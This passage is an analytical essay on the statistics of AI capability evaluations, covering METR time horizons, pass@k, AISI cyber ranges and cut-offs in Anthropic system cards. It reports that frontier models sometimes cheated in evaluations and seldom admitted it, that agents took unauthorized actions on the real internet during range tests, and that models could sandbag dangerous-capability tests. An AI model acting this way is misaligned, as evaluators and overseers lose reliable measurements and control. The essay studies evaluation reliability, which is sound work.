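If the slope were known, the information that one run gives about ln h would be β²P(1 − P), which is greatest when P is one half. A run on a one-minute task would then provide less than a tenth as much information about Opus 4.6's horizon as a run on a 12-hour task. The estimate therefore depends heavily on long tasks, but only 31 of the suite's 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and none takes over 30 hours. Repeating runs on these tasks adds little. If the intraclass correlation is about 0.7, eight runs on each of the 31 tasks give about as much information as single runs on 42 tasks, or on fewer if some of the 31 are related.

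The confidence intervals widen as models approach the end of the suite:

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Upper limit ÷ lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.0 hours | 0.5 to 1.8 | 3.3 |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 5.3 to 66 | 12 |

The first four rows are from METR's announcement of the suite. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, lowering its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. The interval for Opus 4.6 is for the corrected estimate and comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally and writes that it has become very hard to tell capability levels apart in this range. In May 2026, METR added an early version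 of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

Two models may be distinguishable even if the intervals in their rows overlap. METR redraws the tasks separately for each model, although all the models attempt the same suite. Using the same redraws for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 would cancel part of the uncertainty in the comparison, as in any paired design.

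New tasks have narrowed the intervals. The previous suite had 170 tasks, of which 14 took at least eight hours, and the upper limit for Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate. With 31 tasks of that length, it was 2.3 times the estimate. The new suite also changed the estimates. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR attributes such changes mainly to the different tasks and to random variation between runs. Because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the estimated doubling time of the horizon since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

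### How far reasonable choices move the estimate

In the March post, METR examined how much Opus 4.6's horizon depends on the tasks and the analysis. The table gives several alternatives to the headline figure of 11 hours 59 minutes.

| Change to the tasks or analysis | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Use only private tasks | 7 h 11 min |
| Count every run on tasks under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 h |
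| Use the same slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Correct for errors in the human task times | 7 h 38 min |
| Use only private tasks and correct the human times | 5 h 20 min |

The first row shows the effect of removing the 34 tasks whose text and solutions are public, about 15% of the suite. Removing them changed the horizon by no more than 5–10% for most models, but cut it by 40% for Opus 4.6. That drop comes almost entirely from the five tasks of RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. On four of these, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0% to 50% of its runs, and Opus 4.6 in 86% to 100%.

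Training on the public solutions could have produced such a jump, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized the tasks. Opus 4.6 is also good at similar optimization problems elsewhere. METR suspects that the drop just shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

In the second row, better results surprisingly give the model a shorter 50% horizon, because easy tasks affect the slope of the fitted curve. Opus 4.6 sometimes fails very easy tasks. A steep curve would make such failures almost impossible, so the fitted curve is shallower and stays above 50% up to longer task lengths. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at 9 hours instead of 12, while the 80% horizon nearly doubles.

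Using one slope for all models avoids much of this problem. When METR left out one task family at a time and predicted the results on it, a common slope was the most accurate version it tried. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, confirmed this with 26 models, finding that the common slope did better on 11 of their 12 measures of predictive accuracy.

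The human times are a further source of error. For 29% of the tasks, METR relies on an expert's estimate because it has no valid human timings. Only 5 of the 31 longest tasks have measured times. METR calculates that 80% of single human timings are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of 4. The times for the tasks that look longest are probably too high, since a large upward error can put a task in that group. METR corrects for this by adding artificial noise and extrapolating back to no noise, but the correction is itself very uncertain.

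All five changes lower the estimate, and the last brings it almost to the bottom of the 5.3-to-66-hour interval. METR concludes that reasonable analyses generally stay within its intervals, and considers the choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction. But an interval is meant to cover random error around a sound estimate. If most plausible corrections would lower the estimate, the true value is more likely to be in the lower part of the interval, and 12 hours is best read as a high central estimate for this model.

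### Critics of the time horizon

Nguyen and Fithian object to the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. They let the data determine the shape of the relationship and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller advance than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An interval that looks symmetrical on METR's logarithmic chart can cover much more capability on one side than on the other.

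*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation, which widened the intervals by 14%. Including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, whereas METR's own correction lowered them. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical spread between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The trend is therefore better established than any single point on it, because an error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor doesn't affect how fast they grow.

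Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's time horizons with data from inside AI companies. Extrapolating METR's results gives an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026. According to Naam, that is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for real research work, about 12 minutes, and 177 times Google's. Part of the gap may arise because the 26.7 hours was converted from another capability index. But METR also warns that its tasks are much cleaner than most real work and that agents do worse on messy tasks. A bootstrap over the existing task families can't measure this gap, because no resample includes the messy work those families lack.

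### Estimates since August 2026

METR published further results on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended ones. In one of the open-ended tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

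Longer tasks address the shortage at the top of the suite, but evaluators sometimes have to judge a model before they have many suitable items. METR's (2026) pre-release evaluation concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Fable 5.1, an earlier Anthropic model, on tasks with checkable results. METR based this mainly on one task, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher at Anthropic. Repeated runs could show that the improvement on that task was real, but a single item gives no estimate of how much the improvement varies between tasks, so the runs could not produce an error bar for checkable tasks in general. METR had to rely on what Anthropic told it for the broader conclusion.

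## What does success on a few items show about danger?

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over an entire simulated company network in AISI's tests, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. A reader could draw any of three conclusions from this result:

- The model can take over this network. This is an *existence claim*, and one genuine success proves it.
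- The model takes over this network on about 30% of attempts. This is a *reliability claim*, and more runs make it more precise.
- The model can take over other company networks. This is a *generalization claim*, and the evidence for it depends mainly on how many different networks the evaluator has tried.

Repeated runs on one network can show that a model is able to take it over and measure how often it does so, but they add little evidence about other networks. AISI's network is a simulation, so the danger depends mostly on whether the model could also take over the real networks that criminals want to break into.

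### At least one success in k attempts

An attacker who can retry needs only one success. The measure *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. For one item with success rate p and independent runs,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If p is 0.3, ten runs all fail with a probability of 0.7^10, or about 3%, so pass@10 is 97%.

The evaluator averages pass@k over a set of items, and the result depends on how success rates vary between items. A model that solves each item on 30% of runs has a pass@10 of 97%, while a model that always solves 30% of the items and never solves the others has a pass@10 of 30%.

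Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, give an unbiased estimator. If an item has c successes in r runs,

estimate of pass@k = 1 − C(r − c, k) / C(r, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain no success. With 3 successes in 10 runs, the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 92%.

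Putting the observed rate of 0.3 into the first formula would give only 83%. This method gives results that are too low on average, because underestimating p lowers the result by more than overestimating p by the same amount raises it. The unbiased estimator needs at least k runs. With exactly k runs, it is crude because it gives 100% after any success and 0% otherwise. Chen and colleagues made 200 runs per problem to estimate pass@k for k up to 100.

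OpenAI tested Codex, an early programming model, on the HumanEval problems. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100. Its success rate varied enormously from problem to problem. If all the problems had been equally difficult for it, 100 attempts would have solved practically all of them. On one problem, Codex succeeded on 0.5% of runs, so 100 attempts would produce a solution only 39% of the time.

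Retrying helps much less if the user can't recognize a success. Codex-S, an improved version of Codex, solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt. With 100 attempts and unit tests to pick out a working program, it solved 77.5%, a gain of about 40 points. When Chen and colleagues instead picked the program with the highest average token probability, it solved 44.5%, a gain of about 7 points.

Someone breaking into a network can usually tell whether an attempt has worked, while someone following a model's instructions for a long laboratory procedure may not find out for weeks. Cyberattack attempts can also be cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of one full-length attempt at its simulated network at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, although neither model was among the strongest by then.

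The formula also assumes that a failure leaves the next attempt unaffected. Suppose half of all failed attempts alert the defenders, who then lock the attacker out for good. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, it has a 35% chance of causing a lockout, so the attacker's chance of ever getting in is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.35), or 46%, even with unlimited attempts.

### Success on every attempt

A company that uses an AI agent for customer service needs it to work every time. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduced *pass^k*, the probability that all k runs succeed. For one item with success rate p, it equals p^k, and the unbiased estimator from c successes in r runs is C(c, k)/C(r, k). At a success rate of 30%, pass^10 is about 6 in a million, while pass@10, the probability that at least one of 10 runs succeeds, is 97%.

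GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks in τ-bench on a single run, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If its success rate had been 61% on every task, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have solved some tasks very reliably.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* ran 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each task. Models that could solve a task often failed to do so consistently, and two years of large gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability. This inconsistency is a problem for companies that want to use the models, but it is little protection against an attacker who can retry. Low reliability limits the danger more when a single failure would end the attempt, for example by exposing an attacker who has to stay hidden.

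### The Bayesian critique of pass@k

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues argue in *Don't Pass@k* (2025) that evaluators should stop using pass@k to rank models. Pass@k varies widely between sets of runs, especially when k is close to the number of runs, and its uncertainty has no simple formula. They recommend a Bayesian estimate of the average success rate with a credible interval. With a uniform prior, this estimate ranks models in the same order as their plain average scores.

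They tested how many runs per question a ranking needed before it settled into the order given by all 80 runs. On two mathematics contests, their method needed 44.2 and 27.1 runs on average, compared with 69.5 and 48.5 for the best version of pass@k. Close comparisons take many runs even with their method. For two simulated models with success rates of 60.8% and 62.1% on 30 questions, it took 199 runs per question before the ranking was right about 95% of the time.

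The contest comparison favours their method because the order from all 80 runs is a ranking by average success. The comparison shows that pass@k is a noisy way to rank models by their averages. An evaluator who wants to know what a persistent attacker could achieve is interested in a different quantity, for which pass@k can correctly put models in a different order. In Wang's example, a model overtakes a more accurate one when it gets enough attempts.

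The advice about uncertainty still applies. For a single item, the evaluator can calculate an interval for p and convert both ends to pass@k.

### AISI's cyber ranges

By May 2026, AISI had two cyber ranges. "The Last Ones" simulates a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that the 32-step attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" focuses on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. In both, the model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

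In later tests, AISI found that a newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) then jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 had one completion, while the strongest models tested earlier had up to seven (CAISI, 2026).

| Model | Completed attempts | 95% interval for the success rate |
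|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Most reliable model tested before Kimi K3 | 7 of 10 | 35% to 93% |

These are *exact intervals*, also called Clopper–Pearson intervals. They exclude a success rate only if it would produce a result at least this high, or at least this low, less than 2.5% of the time. They are slightly wider than Wilson intervals.

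All five models can take over the network, but ten runs give only a very rough estimate of how reliably they do it. For the first Mythos checkpoint, the interval for pass@10 extends from about 50% to almost 100%. The count can also differ slightly between reports. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives 2 completions in 10 attempts for GPT-5.5, one fewer than AISI's later figure.

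The results of the two Mythos checkpoints on this range don't differ significantly. If both had the same success rate, nine completions in 20 attempts would split at least as unevenly as 3 and 6 about 37% of the time. With uniform priors, the probability that the later checkpoint has the higher rate is 90%. AISI would need about 40 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if the true rates were 30% and 60%.

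The results on the other range, Cooling Tower, strengthen the case for an improvement. The first checkpoint could not complete it, while the later one completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI also counts how many steps a model completes. The first Mythos checkpoint averaged 22 of 32, so its seven incomplete runs averaged about 18. Kimi K3 averaged 17, or about 15 in its nine incomplete runs. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16, almost the same as Kimi K3, but of the two only Kimi K3 had a complete run, which shows that it can finish all 32 steps.

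AISI's charts show the spread between runs as a band from the worst run to the best. Such a band tends to widen as an evaluator adds runs, while the uncertainty of the average shrinks, so the band doesn't measure that uncertainty.

More recent models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, have also solved AISI's harder range, Zero Energy.

### From a range to real networks

AISI concluded from the first Mythos results that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems once it had access to the network. CAISI drew the same conclusion about Kimi K3 from a single completed run. If this conclusion means that the models could take over some such networks, the evidence for it is good, because AISI's experts built the range to resemble one.

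The results are much weaker evidence of how many such networks the models could take over. Suppose the range were a random draw from all small, weakly defended networks. If a model takes over the one network it tries, a uniform prior gives a 95% credible interval of 16% to 99% for the share of these networks it can take over. If it takes over two out of two, the interval is 29% to 99%.

The ranges are also easier than many real networks, as AISI acknowledges. They have no active defenders or defensive software, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. The designers built in a path to full control, which a real network may not have. AISI therefore says it can't be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

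AISI is also cautious about the ranges in its own analysis. It estimates cyber time horizons only from its larger suite of short tasks, because two ranges are too few. When it compared open and closed models, it treated the range results as weaker evidence than the results from 70 short tasks.

Other tests show how much the missing defences can matter. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) reports that AI attackers succeeded 41% to 100% of the time on undefended networks. The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.6 defend two of the networks. In a military scenario, the attacker took over none of the roughly 15 machines. In a company scenario, the defender reduced the number of compromised machines by 45% and tripled the time it took to compromise them. These two scenarios show that a defender can make a large difference, but the results differ too much to predict its effect on another network. RAND's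 *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends testing models against active defenders.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, makes its tests more realistic by using commercial software and hardware as targets. According to its *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, these targets have no planted weaknesses and no set path to a solution. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently exploit serious weaknesses in a range of targets, but not in fully hardened ones. The model scored 100% on the company's short network-attack tasks. Tests on varied real products are better evidence that a model's abilities generalize than any number of repeated runs on one simulated network, and they also show where the abilities stop generalizing.

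There is some direct evidence that the skills transfer. AISI used several models to look for weaknesses in its own research platform. One found a five-step way for an ordinary user to reach other users' data. The model used less than £150 in tokens, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed the weakness. AISI compares the skills involved to those it tests in its ranges. The platform is again a single system, but nobody built it as a test.

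### Shortcuts

A success supports a claim about a capability only if the model used that capability. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching the goal through an action that breaks the rules or falls outside the task's scope. Examples include searching the internet for the solution and attacking the evaluation software. AISI doesn't assume that the model intends to deceive anyone.

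All five models in AISI's analysis sometimes tried to cheat in its cyber evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These are probably underestimates, because the AI monitor AISI used to detect cheating may have missed some cases.

Repeated runs make an existence claim more vulnerable to this problem. Suppose a model succeeds through an unnoticed shortcut on 1% of runs. This barely changes its average score, but the probability of at least one false success is 10% in ten runs and 63% in 100, by the same formula as pass@k. An evaluator who makes many attempts and reports a single success therefore needs to check that success carefully.

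A flaw in the test also distorts reliability claims more when there are few items. If the test environment has a flaw, the model may exploit it on every run, and more runs will then seem to confirm the result. In a test of 400 items, a flaw in one item can change the score by at most a quarter of a percentage point.

On the other hand, evaluators can examine a few successful runs much more closely than hundreds. AISI manually reviews transcripts for all its published capability evaluations, and to the best of its knowledge no model has cheated successfully in the results it reports. It can't rely on models to disclose cheating, because when asked about their attempts, they described them as wrong less than half the time. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote down no reasoning for the attempt in 87% of its cases.

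The test itself can also cause problems. In July 2026, agents in AISI's range tests took unauthorized actions on the real internet in 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Some of the runs had misconfigured instructions that made the task look impossible to solve within its limits. AISI is now checking its earlier evaluations for similar behaviour.

### Does one long task sample many skills?

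Defenders of small test sets can reply that one long, realistic task provides as much evidence as many short ones. To complete The Last Ones, a model has to explore the network, find weaknesses, move between machines and keep track of its progress over 32 steps. A single complete run shows that it can do all of these things together.

Success on short tasks can't show whether a model can complete a long sequence of steps. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* notes that models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put them in sequence or recover from their own mistakes. Even without these problems, small error rates compound. If a model has an independent 96% chance of completing each of 32 steps, it has only a 27% chance of completing them all.

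Yao and colleagues also favor quality over quantity. They carefully made a small set of tasks, and argue that running each one several times gives reliable insights into models. But of the 50 tasks in their airline test, other researchers later found errors in 24, so *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* used only the remaining 26. If a test has only one or two tasks, one such error can invalidate the whole result.

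The reply is right that one long task is much stronger evidence than one short task, and that only long tasks can test whether a model can carry out a whole attack. But that doesn't make 32 steps equivalent to 32 items, because they all take place in one network, which one team designed without defenders. If results on steps in the same network correlate at 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 31 × 0.3 = 10.3, so the 32 steps provide about as much information as three steps from three different networks. The 0.3 is only an illustration, and an evaluator with one network can't measure the actual correlation.

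A long task also tests later skills only if the model reaches them. A run that stops at step 18 provides no information about the remaining 14 steps. The first Mythos checkpoint got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of Cooling Tower, so AISI could not conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

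## When can failure show that a model is not dangerous?

One genuine success proves that a model can do something dangerous, but failures, however many, only set an upper limit on how often it would succeed. Whether that limit applies to a few tasks or a wider range depends on how the evaluator divided the runs among tasks. Ten failed attempts at one simulated company network are moderate evidence about the model's success rate on that network, but almost no evidence about its success rate on others.

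### What zero successes rule out

If a model's success rate on an item is p, then r independent runs all fail with probability (1 − p)^r. After r failures, an evaluator can reject any success rate that would have made this result less than 5% likely. The highest rate that remains is

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/r).

This is a one-sided 95% bound. It is 26% after ten failures and 3.0% after 100. For large r the bound is close to 3/r, which statisticians call the *rule of three*.

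An upper bound of 26% on the success rate is not very reassuring if an attacker can retry, because at that rate ten attempts have a 95% chance of at least one success. To show that ten attempts have at most a 5% chance of any success, evaluators would need to see about 584 failures in a row. At AISI's estimate of $85 per attempt for Claude Opus 4.6 on its simulated network, those attempts would cost about $50,000.

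The same formula works for items. Suppose an evaluator draws n items at random from a class, and the model fails all of them however many times it is run. If the model can solve a share s of the class, the chance of drawing n items it can't solve is (1 − s)^n, so the upper bound on s is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). With ten items, the model might still be able to solve up to 26% of the class, and with one item, up to 95%. More runs on the same items can't lower these bounds.

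Running many items once each bounds the average success rate. A single run on a randomly drawn item succeeds with probability equal to the class average, however much success rates vary within the class. If a model fails 1,000 different items once each, the average is therefore at most about 0.3%.

The table applies these bounds to 400 runs that all failed.

| Items × runs per item | Upper bound for the tested items | Upper bound for the class average |
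|---|---|---|
| 400 × 1 | 95% | 0.7% |
| 40 × 10 | 26% | 7.2% |
| 10 × 40 | 7.2% | 26% |
| 1 × 400 | 0.7% | 95% |

The bound in the middle column holds for whichever tested item the model is best at. The bound in the last column holds even in the worst case, where the model always solves some items and never solves the rest. If the success rate were the same on every item, the bound for the class average would be 0.7% in all four rows. But when every run fails, the data can't show how success rates vary across items, because the estimates of between-item and within-item variance are both zero.

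An evaluator would need to see a model fail on all of 299 randomly drawn networks to claim that it can take over fewer than 1% of the networks in a class. AISI had two cyber ranges in May 2026. Evaluators also seldom draw items at random, so the real uncertainty is usually larger than the formula gives.

### Two worlds with the same average

A model that succeeds on 1% of runs overall might solve each item on 1% of runs (the *even world*), or it might always solve 1% of the items and never solve the others (the *split world*).

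| | Even world | Split world |
|---|---|---|
| Expected successes when 1,000 items are run once | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of any success when 10 items are run 100 times each | over 99.99% | 10% |
| Chance that 100 attempts at one target include a success | 63% | 1% |
| Chance that one attempt at each of 100 targets includes a success | 63% | 63% |

In the even world, the model has a 1% chance of solving any item on each run. In the split world, it always solves 1% of items and never solves the rest. One run on each of 1,000 randomly drawn items can't distinguish the two, because each result has a 1% chance of being a success in both. Running ten items 100 times each almost always reveals the danger in the even world by producing at least one success. In the split world, it produces 1,000 failures about 90% of the time, because the evaluator probably draws ten items that the model can't solve.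 An evaluator who sees 1,000 failures on ten items can therefore practically rule out the even world, but has learned little about whether the split world is real.

The difference between the worlds matters most to the owner of a particular network. In the even world, an attacker who makes 300 attempts on that network gets in about 95% of the time. In the split world, 99% of owners are safe from any number of attempts, and the other 1% have no protection. A criminal who is willing to break into any network can attack many once each and do equally well in both worlds.

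Suppose a model solves about ten of 1,000 items when each is run once. Rerunning those ten can show whether the model always solves 1% of the items and never solves the rest, or has a 1% chance of solving each item. In the first case, all ten reruns succeed. In the second, there is only about a 10% chance that any of them does. This takes just 1,010 or so runs in total, but it works only if the first round produces some successes to rerun.

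Current models can be close to either world. The typical model on LeetCode had an intraclass correlation of about 0.74, which put it closer to the split world than GPT-4o was on the hardest GAIA questions, where the correlation was 0.30.

### Events too rare to sample directly

Some failures of AI models matter even if they happen once in a million uses. By the rule of three, ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 runs without a failure, and ruling out a rate above 1 in a billion takes about 3 billion. Researchers therefore try to estimate such rates without waiting for a failure to happen.

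*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared four methods of estimating the probability of a rare event in very small language models. The event was a model choosing a particular token after reading a random input. The models always chose their most probable token, so each input worked like an item that needs only one run. The reference probabilities came from about 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution. An event with a probability of 1 in a billion would occur only about four times in that many inputs.

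Two of the methods search for inputs that trigger the event and then correct for having searched. For the rarest targets, they often found no such input and estimated the probability as zero when it was actually higher. A third method, which recombines parts of the models' internal activations, avoided zeros but tended to overestimate the probability, especially for the rarest events. Parulekar and Liu's method was more accurate on average, but its errors varied more between targets.

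The differences between targets were much larger than the variation between repeated estimates for the same target. Rerunning the method on one target would therefore give similar estimates each time, even when they were badly wrong. To learn how large the errors are, researchers have to test the method on many targets with known probabilities.

The best method also depends on whether overestimates or underestimates are worse. The method that overestimated did better when the scoring penalized underestimates heavily, and Parulekar and Liu suggest that such a method may be preferable for audits of catastrophic risk.

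They also describe a forecasting approach by Jones and colleagues that combines repetition with breadth. It uses repeated sampling to measure how likely each query is to produce a harmful behaviour, then applies extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, to predict how the risk grows when users send far more queries than the evaluators did. This kind of forecast needs some sign of risk in the smaller sample. In the split world, all ten items would usually have rates of exactly zero, leaving no trend to extend.

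### Cut-offs in a system card

AI developers compare test results with cut-offs when deciding which safeguards a new model needs. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes several such comparisons for biological and chemical weapons. A model crosses the first of Anthropic's two thresholds, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known types of these weapons. It crosses the second, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop new types.

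One test for CB-1 measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that evade screening by gene-synthesis companies. Mythos 5.1 met all the grading criteria for 1 of 10 pathogens, and Anthropic's cut-off for even "low concern" is 10 out of 10.

That cut-off is very hard to reach. A model that could succeed on 90% of such pathogens would succeed on all ten in a random set only 35% of the time. To reach the cut-off 95% of the time, it would have to succeed on 99.5% of such pathogens. Missing it is weak evidence of safety, especially since one dangerous pathogen may be enough to cause a catastrophe. If the ten were a random sample, the result of 1 in 10 gives a 95% interval of 0.3% to 45% for the share of similar pathogens on which the model would succeed.

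Anthropic already treats Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities and applies the corresponding safeguards. It doesn't rely on this result to call the model safe, and it plans to retire the test because the grader may accept designs that wouldn't work and reject some that would.

Another CB-1 test consists of two long virology tasks with a cut-off of 0.80. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on one and 0.87 on the other. If scores varied between runs with an illustrative standard deviation of 0.10, it would take nearly 400 runs to distinguish a true score of 0.81 from 0.80. With two tasks, a t-interval for the average over similar tasks would run from 0.46 to the maximum of 1.

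Since these scores were above the cut-off, an error would at worst lead Anthropic to apply safeguards that the model didn't need. The same uncertainty is more dangerous when a score falls just below a cut-off. Suppose a developer rules out a capability if a model averages less than 50% on 45 hard tasks, each run ten times, and the model scores 47%. At an intraclass correlation of 0.7, the standard error is 1.3 points for benchmark accuracy and 6.4 points for generalized accuracy. The model is very probably below 50% on these 45 tasks, but has roughly a one-in-three chance of being above 50% on the wider class of tasks. The developer would need a score below about 39% to show with 95% confidence that the model's average on the wider class is below 50%.

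For CB-2, Anthropic used two automated tests. In one, the model has to analyse measurements of RNA sequences and design better sequences. Mythos 5.1 made eight attempts, and Anthropic compared them with the results of 57 people with relevant skills. The model's average exceeded the first cut-off, the 75th percentile of the human scores, on both parts of the task. One attempt scored higher on prediction than the best human.

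Eight attempts measure the model's performance on this one task reasonably well, but the human standard is uncertain. With 57 people, the true 75th percentile could plausibly be between the 64th and 86th percentiles of the observed scores. And because the model was tested on only one task, the result doesn't show how it would compare with people on other biological design problems.

Anthropic calls both automated CB-2 tests "necessary but insufficient" indicators of the abilities they target. A test of a necessary skill is good for ruling out danger, because a model that clearly lacks the skill can't complete the project without help. Mythos 5.1 exceeded a cut-off on both tests, so neither could rule out danger from that model.

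Anthropic's conclusion that the model had not reached CB-2 therefore relied mainly on human judgement. Experts who worked with the model found that it rarely produced new ideas, judged strategy poorly and made mistakes that took expertise to catch. No expert gave it the top rating, "comparable to world-leading expert". The reported chemistry ratings come from three experts, two of whom compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist while the third gave it zero. If these three were a random sample, up to 63% of such experts could still give the top rating. The experts' consistent descriptions of the model's weaknesses are better evidence than the number of experts who didn't give it the top rating.

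In a related exercise, two teams with specialist biologists and three with generalists used AI to plan a defence against a crop disease. The specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. With five teams, even a perfect separation of the two kinds would happen by chance one time in ten, so the exercise was too small to show whether specialists have an advantage.

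### Failures under one setup

All the bounds so far apply to the model as the evaluator ran it, with one set of prompts, tools and spending limits. An attacker may use better prompts and tools or spend more. If the evaluator's setup prevents the model from showing an ability, more runs will only repeat the failure, and more items may do the same.

Tests at one computing budget can understate what a model can do with a larger one. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens per attempt, the best of them, Claude Opus 4.6, completed an average of 9.8 of the 32 steps in the simulated company network. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens, which requires no technical skill from the user, improved performance by up to 59%. Hundreds of runs at the lower budget would have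 measured the 9.8 average very precisely but would not have revealed this improvement.

Performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, and UK AISI observed no plateau. A failure at 100 million tokens therefore doesn't show what would happen with a billion. None of the seven models completed the network attack, and the best single run reached step 22. Claude Mythos Preview completed it a few months later, so the earlier failures didn't show that later models would fail too.

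Feedback from earlier attempts can also affect results. In a second version of the RNA task, Anthropic gave each model eight graded reports from an older model's attempts, twice as many tokens and a much longer time limit. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. An evaluator who had run only the original eight attempts would have underestimated what the model could do for a user who keeps refining the work.

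Safety training can also hide a capability, because a model that refuses a task scores the same as one that can't do it. For several tests, Anthropic therefore used a version of Mythos 5.1 without the training to refuse harmful requests. That version still occasionally refused or underperformed. Anthropic suspects it also had more pronounced weaknesses than the released model, which slightly lowers Anthropic's confidence in the conclusion about CB-2.

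The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that evaluations without effective elicitation can significantly misestimate what a model can do. An evaluator looking for the upper limit of a capability may need to change the prompts between runs, and should record each change and its effect.

Spreading repeated runs across different setups is often better than making them all identical. Suppose an evaluator has 400 runs for one item and ten plausible setups, only one of which works, with a success rate of 20% per run. If the evaluator puts all 400 runs into one randomly chosen setup, they have a 10% chance of finding the ability. If they give each setup 40 runs, the chance is more than 99.9%. This is the same calculation as in the two-worlds example, with setups in place of items. The difference is that an attacker can look for the best setup, so the maximum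 success rate across setups matters more than the average.

Evaluators can also include easier tasks that the model is known to solve. If it fails those too, the setup is probably at fault. This check can't detect *sandbagging*, in which a model recognizes a dangerous-capability test and deliberately performs badly on it. Such a model could pass the easy tasks and fail the dangerous ones every time.

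### Arguments from limited capability

Failure gives the strongest evidence of safety when the failed tasks are easier than a harmful project, test skills that the project requires, and cover many different cases. If a model with good tools fails on hundreds of varied one-hour programming tasks, it is very unlikely to run a month-long research project alone, and an evaluator can conclude this without building month-long tests.

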